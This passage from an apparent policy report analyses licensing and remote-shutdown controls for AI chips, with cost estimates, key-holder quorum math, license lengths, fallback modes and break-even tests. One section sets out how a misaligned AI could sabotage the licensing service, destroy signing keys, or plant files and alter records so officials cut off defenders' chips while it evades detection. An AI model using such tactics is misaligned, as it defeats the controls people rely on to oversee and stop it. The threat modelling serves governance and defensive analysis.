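Repairs might also go faster than they did in 2024. A data center's staff can work on thousands of identical machines in one place, whereas the Windows computers belonged to many organizations. But if the repair required new firmware, the staff would have to wait for the chip maker to write, test and sign it.

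### What a million stopped chips would cost

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for renting an H100 in mid-October 2026. Customers of specialized AI cloud companies were paying about $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, the daily rental value of a million H100s is

1,000,000 × 24 × $2.74 ≈ $66 million.

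At the advertised price it is about $85 million. If the chips stayed idle for the ten days that CrowdStrike's customers took to recover almost fully, the lost computing would be worth about $660 million at the lower price.

Rental value is only a rough guide to the damage. If a million chips disappeared from the market, customers would compete for those that remained and rents would probably rise. Some customers, such as a bank that could no longer screen payments for fraud, would also lose far more than the rent.

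### A misaligned AI stops its opponents' chips

A misaligned AI might attack the licensing system to stop the computers that people were using against it. Security teams would want to use AI systems to search networks for its copies and repair the flaws it was exploiting. If those systems ran on chips with the shutdown control while the misaligned AI ran on older chips without it, a general shutdown would stop only the defenders' systems.

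Suppose the defenders have a million covered chips and 50,000 uncovered ones, and the misaligned AI is running on 20,000 uncovered chips. The defenders begin with more than 50 times as much computing power as the AI. If the AI destroyed the signing keys or kept the licensing service down until every license had expired, they would have only two and a half times as much.

This attack could be easier than forging licenses, because the AI would only have to break the licensing service to stop other people's chips, and it might not matter if everyone noticed. The AI would need a steady supply of valid licenses to keep itself running on covered chips, and it would probably have to stay hidden to get them. GPT-6 Astra's lack of progress at evading detection is therefore much less reassuring about sabotage than about key theft.

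The AI could also trick officials into shutting down the defenders' chips. If it left copies of its files on a security company's servers, or altered the authority's records to make the company look infected, officials might refuse to renew the company's licenses. In an emergency, they would be under pressure to act before checking the evidence properly.

Keeping the chips stopped would be harder for the AI. Officials could bring replacement licensing computers online and deliver licenses by hand if the signing keys had survived on machines the AI could not reach. Long-lasting licenses would give them more time to do this.

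### A state disables a rival's chips in a crisis

Suppose state A sells a million covered chips to state B and keeps sole control of the keys. During a later confrontation over disputed territory, A stops renewing B's one-week licenses, and B's chips stop gradually over the next seven days. At the lower H100 price, B loses computing worth about $230 million in the first week and $66 million a day after that. B also loses whatever its armed forces and intelligence agencies were doing with the chips.

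A might find this more tempting than a conventional attack, because it would kill nobody directly and A could restore the licenses as part of a settlement. A could also shut down a small share of the chips first, as a warning. The main deterrent might be commercial, since every other country with A's chips would see that A was willing to cut off a customer.

B would get more warning if A refused to renew licenses than if A sent a stop command. B would notice the first refused renewals while most of its chips were still working, leaving it several days to negotiate, move important work to other machines or retaliate. With a stop command, A could disable every chip it could reach in the opening minutes of a war, much as the intruder did to Viasat's modems.

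### A state acts first or refuses covered chips

A threat of this kind could make B more dangerous before A had done anything. Suppose B expects a war with A sooner or later, and thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning with its chips and a 30 percent chance without them. If B thinks A is as likely as not to cut off its chips before the war starts, its chance of winning if it waits is

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 percent.

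B therefore has a reason to attack while its chips still work. A government that did not expect a war would have no such reason, but it might still pay a laboratory to break the locks in advance or prepare a cyberattack to use in retaliation.

B could avoid most of this danger by refusing to buy covered chips. It would then have to make its own or find another supplier, and it might have to accept slower chips. A would lose any power to stop B's chips, including in an emergency that threatened both countries.

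China's response to a weaker proposal suggests it might refuse. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the US government had allowed H20 sales to China to resume only about two weeks earlier. According to the regulator, unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator also cited calls in Congress for location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

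Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which contained no further evidence of a remote shutdown function. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, and suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese-made chips.

A summons can be a step toward a formal security review, though it is not itself a penalty. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed the regulator's review less than two months after it began. Geopolitechs reports that some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and that other Chinese companies became wary of the firm.

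China also wants to depend less on foreign chips for commercial and strategic reasons, so the summons does not prove that it feared a shutdown. But the bill it objected to, the Chip Security Act, was about locating chips. A compulsory license would give the regulator a much stronger case, because the chips would stop without approval from abroad.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia published a fuller reply in English and Chinese in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. By then the company was trying to reassure Chinese customers and persuade American lawmakers not to require new controls.

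Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". A kill switch would create a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers of protection so that no one flaw can bring down a system. Nvidia compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It rejects a comparison with tools for finding or wiping a lost phone, because those are optional and the owner controls them.

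Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Security researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it because the government had access.

Nvidia's best argument is the one about a single point of failure, and it applies directly to licensing. A quorum can spread the power to sign among several people, but every chip still depends on their combined approval. Nvidia's other arguments are less convincing. It lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the machines that contain its processors, but the licensing proposals concern powerful AI chips in data centers. It also treats secret backdoors and openly announced controls as much the same, although a buyer can read the rules of a published license before deciding whether to accept it.

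### The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's criticism

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, applied similar reasoning to the Chip Security Act. It pointed out that manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. An attacker who found a flaw in the required mechanism might therefore locate or disable chips in American government, military and business systems. Lives could be at risk if those systems had no backup.

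The Center's main evidence that the bill could lead to kill switches was section 4(b) of the Senate version, which would have the Departments of Commerce and Defense study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch. That conclusion goes too far, since the section called for a study and Congress could have ignored its findings.

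The Center's criticism of actual licensing proposals is stronger. It named RAND's offline licensing and the CNAS plan, and warned that attackers could use such controls to make all US-made semiconductors useless. "All" is an exaggeration, because the attack would affect only covered chips. RAND's fallback would also leave those chips with 1 percent of their performance, though most owners would find that little better than nothing.

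The Center also warned that older chips might keep flaws that manufacturers had fixed in newer ones, so security teams would have to manage them for years. It added that foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers if American chips were slower or seemed less trustworthy.

### The supporters' replies

Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that the bill is about chip location. In *The Chip Security Act* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accuses opponents of misrepresenting the bill as a call for kill switches.

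The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that a location check cannot disable a chip because the software only estimates the chip's position, to within about 50 miles. A chip moved to a prohibited country keeps working at full speed. The check also cannot read the owner's data, which the Action Fund considers a basic difference from the Clipper chip.

These replies are convincing for location checks. If an attacker disabled the servers that perform the checks, chip makers would lose track of some chips, but owners could keep using those chips. An attacker might fake a chip's location and get an honest owner investigated, but that would not stop the chip.

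However, the Action Fund overstates the legal protection. It claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the text it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. A chip maker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law. The Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's statement that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors, but it leaves out Nvidia's word "optional", which would not apply to the features that the bill would require.

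Supporters of licensing can use only some of these arguments:

| Reply about location checks | Does it extend to licenses? |
|---|---|
| They cannot stop a chip | No. A license works by stopping chips that lack one. |
| The bill does not require a kill switch | No. A licensing law would require chips to stop or slow. |
| They cannot read the owner's data | Yes, for a license that only counts use. A license for particular kinds of work would need more information. |
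| They need only a software update | Partly. Petrie's 2024 design could use a firmware update, but his 2025 design needs new chips. |
| Companies run them openly | Partly. An authority could publish its rules, but an owner could not opt out. |
| They would let the US export more chips safely | Partly. Licenses could also deter smuggling, but buyers would risk a cutoff. |

Supporters of licensing therefore need to show that the power to stop chips is worth the danger and that its holders will not abuse it. Pointing out that the control is public and cannot spy on its users would not address the hacking argument or the fear of coercion.

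The argument about exports depends most on whether foreign buyers trust American chips. The Action Fund says that broad export restrictions already push other countries toward Chinese technology, so location checks would help American companies by making it safer to sell to more places. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* agrees that the checks require neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, but reports that Nvidia sees the same commercial problem with all of them, because any of them could make foreign customers distrust its chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, was still far behind in quality and scale when the article appeared, but if Huawei's chips improve, buyers will give up less by refusing American ones.

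A buyer might also worry that a limited control would expand. Nvidia's location software was an optional update when TRT World described it in late 2025. About a year later, Nvidia made it compulsory for some foreign customers. Representative Foster's planned licensing bill would go further. A foreign government that accepted location checks this year could reasonably ask for a guarantee that they would not become a licensing system after it had bought the chips.

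## Choosing license length, key holders and fallback behavior

Anyone setting up a licensing system has to decide how long a license lasts, who must sign it, and what a chip does without one. Settings that make failed shutdowns rarer usually make false shutdowns more common. Even an escalator's stop button involves this tradeoff, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*. At a station near Boston in February 2026, a man was caught in the steps of an escalator, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. But anyone can press the button, and a needless stop can injure riders.

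Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm. In about 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. Failures to stop a harmful system therefore seem common, but a database of AI harms would contain few cases in which somebody stopped a harmless system by mistake, so it can't show which error happens more often.

### One day, one week or one month

The table compares three license lengths for chips without spare licenses. It assumes that renewals are evenly spread, except in the second row, where an owner has renewed every license just before the authority stops signing. The outage is a three-day failure of the licensing service.

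| | One day | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time a chip keeps running after renewals end | 12 hours | 3.5 days | 15 days |
| Operations 100,000 H100s can still perform | 9 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Chips that stop during the outage | All | 43% | 10% |
| Average idle time per chip in the outage | 2.5 days | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| Licenses per chip over five years | 1,826 | 261 | 61 |

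Of the three licenses, only the one-day license would keep a sudden breakout by 100,000 chips below the threshold of 10^25 operations in the imagined agreement between A and B, but it is also the only one under which a three-day outage would stop every chip.

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a real emergency and *u* the yearly chance of an outage lasting *D* days. Let *h* be the harm from one chip running a day too long in an emergency, averaged over all chips, and *c* the harm from one chip standing idle for a day. If the license length *L* is at least *D*, the expected yearly harm per chip is

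*p* × *h* × *L*/2 + *u* × *c* × *D*²/(2*L*).

The first term grows with *L* and the second shrinks. The total is lowest at

*L* = *D* × √(*uc* / *ph*).

Suppose that *p* is 1 percent, *u* is 10 percent and *D* is three days. An idle H100 loses about $66 a day in rent. If a misaligned AI were doing $1 billion of damage a day, or about $50 a day for each of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, the best license length would be about 11 days. At $10 billion a day it would be three and a half days. Above about $13 billion a day, *ph* exceeds *uc* and the best license in the model is the shortest that owners can manage. These figures are illustrative, and the model assumes that damage falls in proportion to the number of chips stopped. Short licenses would be less valuable than the formula suggests if an AI could do its full damage with a few thousand chips.

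Practical limits may rule out the shortest licenses. If an H100 had only 100 spare bits of permanent memory, Petrie's firmware design could support monthly licenses for five years, but not weekly or daily ones. Frequent renewals also burden data centers that allow no outside connection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG study, suggests delivering licenses through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A diode would suit the firmware design, whose licenses need no fresh request from the chip. It would not work on its own for the 2025 design, because each security block has to send out a random number before the authority can sign.

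License length also affects how long an owner can put off fixing flaws in the control itself. A license can specify the oldest firmware version that may use it, so an owner who wants to keep a flawed version can run it only until the current license expires. With a three-month license, that could be as long as three months after the maker publishes a fix.

Some designers would accept a slow shutdown to protect models already in service from outages. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes a license with a fixed budget and time window that the chip checks locally, and requires that a running model never need to contact the authority. An outage at the authority would do no harm until the window closed, but the authority also could not stop the model before then.

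Officials could also vary the length, using monthly licenses in quiet times and daily ones when they expect trouble. Switching to daily licenses would take up to a month to reach every chip, because the monthly licenses already issued would still be valid, so officials would have to switch before the emergency began.

### How many holders should have to sign

When a license needs signatures from *k* of *n* key holders, an attacker has to compromise *k* holders to forge one and *n* − *k* + 1 to block renewals. If each holder has an independent chance *p* of compromise in a year, the chance that attackers compromise at least *m* of them is the sum, for *i* from *m* to *n*, of

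C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. With five holders and a 10 percent chance for each, the results are as follows:

| Signatures needed | Chance that attackers can forge | Chance that attackers can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

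Forging licenses leads to a failed shutdown because chips keep running, and blocking them leads to a false one because chips stop. Requiring all five regulators to sign almost eliminates forgery, but gives attackers a 41 percent chance each year of being able to stop every chip. Petrie mentions requiring two-thirds of the regulators to sign, which means four of the five. Under that rule, a false shutdown from blocked licenses is far more likely than a failed one from forged licenses.

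Forging a stop command causes a false shutdown and blocking one causes a failed shutdown, the reverse of what happens with licenses. If the command needed all five signatures, attackers could almost never forge it, but they would have a 41 percent chance of being able to block a genuine one. The same quorum therefore doesn't give stop commands the same protection as licenses.

A flaw in software that all five holders share would raise the risks of both forgery and blocking, because the holders would no longer fail independently. If there is a 2 percent chance of a flaw that gives attackers every key, the chance of each rises from 0.9 to 2.8 percent when three signatures are required. Requiring all five would reduce the chance of forgery only to 2 percent and raise the chance of blocking to 42 percent. Using different software would therefore help more than requiring more signatures.

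### Signatures from rival states

Licenses must require signatures from both state A and state B, because otherwise neither could enforce the agreement. If each state independently has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, there is a 1 percent chance that attackers could forge licenses, which takes both states' keys, and a 19 percent chance that they could block them, which takes control of only one state's key.

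Each state could reduce both risks by dividing its key among three separate offices, any two of which could sign for the state. The chance of forgery would then fall to about 0.08 percent and the chance of blocking to 5.5 percent. This would protect against thieves and saboteurs, but not against a government that ordered its offices to stop signing.

Deliberate refusal to sign is especially dangerous if one state, B, has already defeated the control on its own chips. B could stop signing, and A's chips would shut down while B's kept running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, raises this danger for the firmware updates that contain an agreement's rules. It proposes requiring all the approving states to sign any new rules, but letting a majority, or even one state, extend the old ones. No single state could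 then impose new restrictions or disable everyone's chips by refusing to negotiate.

If extensions are easy to sign, a state might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centers. The study suggests that signing devices could number every signature and refuse to produce two that conflict, although it leaves the details to further research. Requiring a majority to sign would also help, but with only three approvers, two could use their majority to make demands of the third. With two approvers, a majority means both, so either A or B could again block an extension by refusing to sign.

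Another option in the study is to accept the veto, on the grounds that AI development could endanger everyone and should continue only with every major party's consent. According to the study, this would be more feasible if chips for research were separate from chips that provide services. A dispute would then halt the training of new models while hospitals and banks kept using existing ones.

### Separate keys for separate batches

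Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips would limit how much one theft could unlock. Suppose that a single key for all chips has a 2 percent yearly chance of theft, and that ten separate keys each have the same chance. The chance that thieves get at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent.

The expected share of chips that thieves can unlock is 2 percent in both cases. Dividing the keys replaces a small chance of losing control of all the chips with a larger chance of losing control of a tenth of them.

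This tradeoff works well for false shutdowns. If a saboteur destroys one of the ten keys, nine-tenths of the chips keep running, and their owners may be able to take over some of the lost work. The tradeoff is less useful against failed shutdowns. A tenth of a fleet of a million H100s could still perform 10^25 operations in 28 hours, or run thousands of copies of a misaligned AI. Batches therefore have to be small to prevent a breakout, and even smaller to contain a misaligned AI.

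The keys also need separate guards, software and buildings, or one intruder could take them all. Data centers probably buy many chips from the same batch, so a hospital's backup machines should come from a different batch than its main ones. Otherwise, losing a single key could stop both.

### What a chip does without a license

The fallback determines how much harm a false shutdown does and how much an attacker can still do after a successful shutdown. The options below differ most in how they affect a misaligned AI and a secret training run.

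| Fallback | Misaligned AI | Secret training run | Hospital that loses its license by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Copies on these chips stop | Stops | Analysis stops |
| 1 percent speed | Copies run 100 times slower | Nearly stops | A 5-second scan analysis takes over 8 minutes |
| 20 percent speed | Copies run 5 times slower | Takes about 5 times as long | The analysis takes 25 seconds |
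| Exemption for clusters of up to 16 chips | Copies can keep running | 16 H100s would need 20 years to reach 10^25 operations | Small systems keep working |
| Exemption for approved programs | An AI in an approved program keeps running | Stops | Approved analysis continues |
| Exemption for hospitals and defense | Copies can hide on exempt chips | A state can use exempt chips | Analysis continues |

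An abrupt halt can do damage even when the authority is right to order it. Perez draws a comparison with chemical plants, where a sudden stop can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators must shut equipment down in a fixed order. A hospital would need a warning before its license ran out, and time to switch to a method that does not depend on AI. The warning could come during the license's last hours, so it would not delay the shutdown.

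The 20 percent figure comes from *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, in which Princeton researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. They limited the chip's access to its shared cache, a small, fast memory near the processor. Adding delays to the cache cut the speed at which a model writes an answer by 80 percent, but barely affected how fast it read the question. Reducing the usable cache mainly slowed the reading instead, so a fallback would have to do both to slow the whole process. The researchers simulated finished models, so the effect on training is less certain.

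Slowing chips down suits a threat that officials are unsure about, because it gives them time to investigate without stopping everyone's work. But an AI that had already broken into a power company could still do harm at a fifth of its normal speed. Slowing all 20.2 million chips to 20 percent of full speed would leave as much computing power as about four million chips at full speed, while slowing them to 1 percent would leave as much as about 200,000.

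Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset" that would permanently guarantee some uses of a chip, such as working on small clusters or running programs that an authority had once approved as safe. They compare it to a bill of rights, since it would limit what an authority could do to owners by refusing a license. The ruleset suits a limit on training because small clusters can't exceed the limit and running an approved model doesn't train a new one.

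The same guarantee could defeat the purpose of a shutdown meant to stop a misaligned AI. A copy of the AI might fit on an exempt cluster, or the AI might be on the approved list. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that nobody could fix a security flaw in a permanent fallback without the users' cooperation. The fallback's speed is also hard to set, because a fast fallback weakens the control and a very slow one hardly protects owners.

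Exempting hospitals and defense would leave a smaller but still serious gap. If 1 percent of the world's AI chips were exempt, those roughly 200,000 chips could run 12,600 copies of an AI at 16 chips each. Long licenses for essential services would be safer than exemptions. With a 90-day license, a hospital's chips would keep running through almost any outage, and the authority could still stop them eventually.

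The authority would have to identify these users in advance. Perez reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and global access returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. An authority that didn't know which chips served hospitals would likewise have to stop too many users or none.

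Restarting needs rules as well. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI and found only seven with binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully explained when operation could resume. Without such rules, a false shutdown could last long after officials found the mistake, because nobody would know who had to approve the next license.

### A break-even test for a misaligned AI

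Whether to install the control at all depends on how often people will need it, how often it will work and how often it will stop chips by mistake. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an emergency that calls for a shutdown, *r* the chance that the control then works, and *f* the yearly chance of a false shutdown. If *H* is the harm averted when the control works and *S* the harm from a false shutdown, the control is worth having on average when

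*p* × *r* × *H* > *f* × *S*, or *H*/*S* > *f* / (*p* × *r*).

Nobody has reliable figures for these chances, so the following ones are only illustrative. With a 1 percent yearly chance of need, a 30 percent chance that the control works and a 2 percent yearly chance of a false shutdown, the threshold is

0.02 / (0.01 × 0.3) ≈ 6.7.

The harm averted must exceed about 6.7 times the harm of a false shutdown. At $66 per chip per day, a ten-day false shutdown of all 20.2 million chips would cost about $13 billion in lost computing, so the control would have to avert more than about $89 billion of damage when it worked. The threshold would be higher if the false shutdown also caused deaths.

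The 30 percent is the least certain figure, because an AI able to cause the emergency may also be able to defeat the control.

| Chance that the control works | Harm averted must exceed the harm of a false shutdown by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 6.7 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 3% | 67 |

An average success rate can hide this problem. Suppose a quarter of emergencies involve weaker AIs, which the control stops 90 percent of the time, and the rest involve stronger ones, which it stops 10 percent of the time. The average success rate is 30 percent. But if each strong AI would do 100 times as much damage as a weak one, the control prevents only about 10 percent of the total damage. The threshold for the average emergency then rises from 6.7 to about 19.

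If the control had a 3 percent chance of success, it would have to avert about $890 billion of damage to make up for the ten-day halt. The case for using licenses against a misaligned AI therefore rests on rare, extreme disasters, where the control is also most likely to fail.

### The same test for an agreement between states

The figures for a treaty would be different. A government might be tempted to break the agreement more often than a dangerous AI would escape, and it would need to unlock many chips to gain much. False shutdowns would also be more common, because coercion would add to accidents and sabotage. Suppose, again only for illustration, that there is a 5 percent yearly chance of an attempted breach, that the licenses stop half of these attempts, and that there is a 4 percent yearly chance of a false shutdown. The threshold is then

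0.04 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 1.6.

This looks much easier to meet, although a shutdown during a military crisis could do far more harm than an accidental outage. The calculation also leaves out the case in which B unlocks its own chips and then stops signing for A. If that has a 1 percent yearly chance of happening and would do ten times as much harm as an ordinary false shutdown, the threshold rises to

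(0.04 + 0.01 × 10) / (0.05 × 0.5) = 5.6.

Licenses can also affect how likely a breach is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models this with two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth *U*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a probability *x* of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to cheat would otherwise win with probability *w*, cheating pays when

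*U* × (1 − *x*) × *w* > 1.

With *U* at 1.5 and *x* at 10 percent, a state gains from cheating only if it expects at least a 74 percent chance of winning (*w*). The study argues that an agreement with verification alone could keep *w* near 50 percent, because the other state could start racing as soon as it detected the breach. Enforced limits might make *w* higher, because a state that had secretly found a way around them could race ahead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips.

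That state would also choose when to cheat. If licenses stopped half of all attempts, a government with an untested method would have a 50 percent chance of success. A government that had secretly unlocked a few thousand chips would know its method worked, and might put its chance at 85 percent. The average success rate is therefore misleading here too, because the governments most likely to cheat are those that have already bypassed the licenses.

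The choice of fallback changes both tests. Suppose that letting approved programs continue reduces the harm of an ordinary false shutdown by 80 percent. Under the treaty, the chance that licenses stop a breach might fall only from 50 to 45 percent, since training a new model would still need a license. Leaving aside the one-sided case, the threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.4 times the harm of a full false shutdown. Against a misaligned AI, which might well be running in an approved program, the chance of success could fall from 30 to 5 percent. The threshold would then rise from 6.7 to 8 times that harm, even though false shutdowns would be much less harmful.
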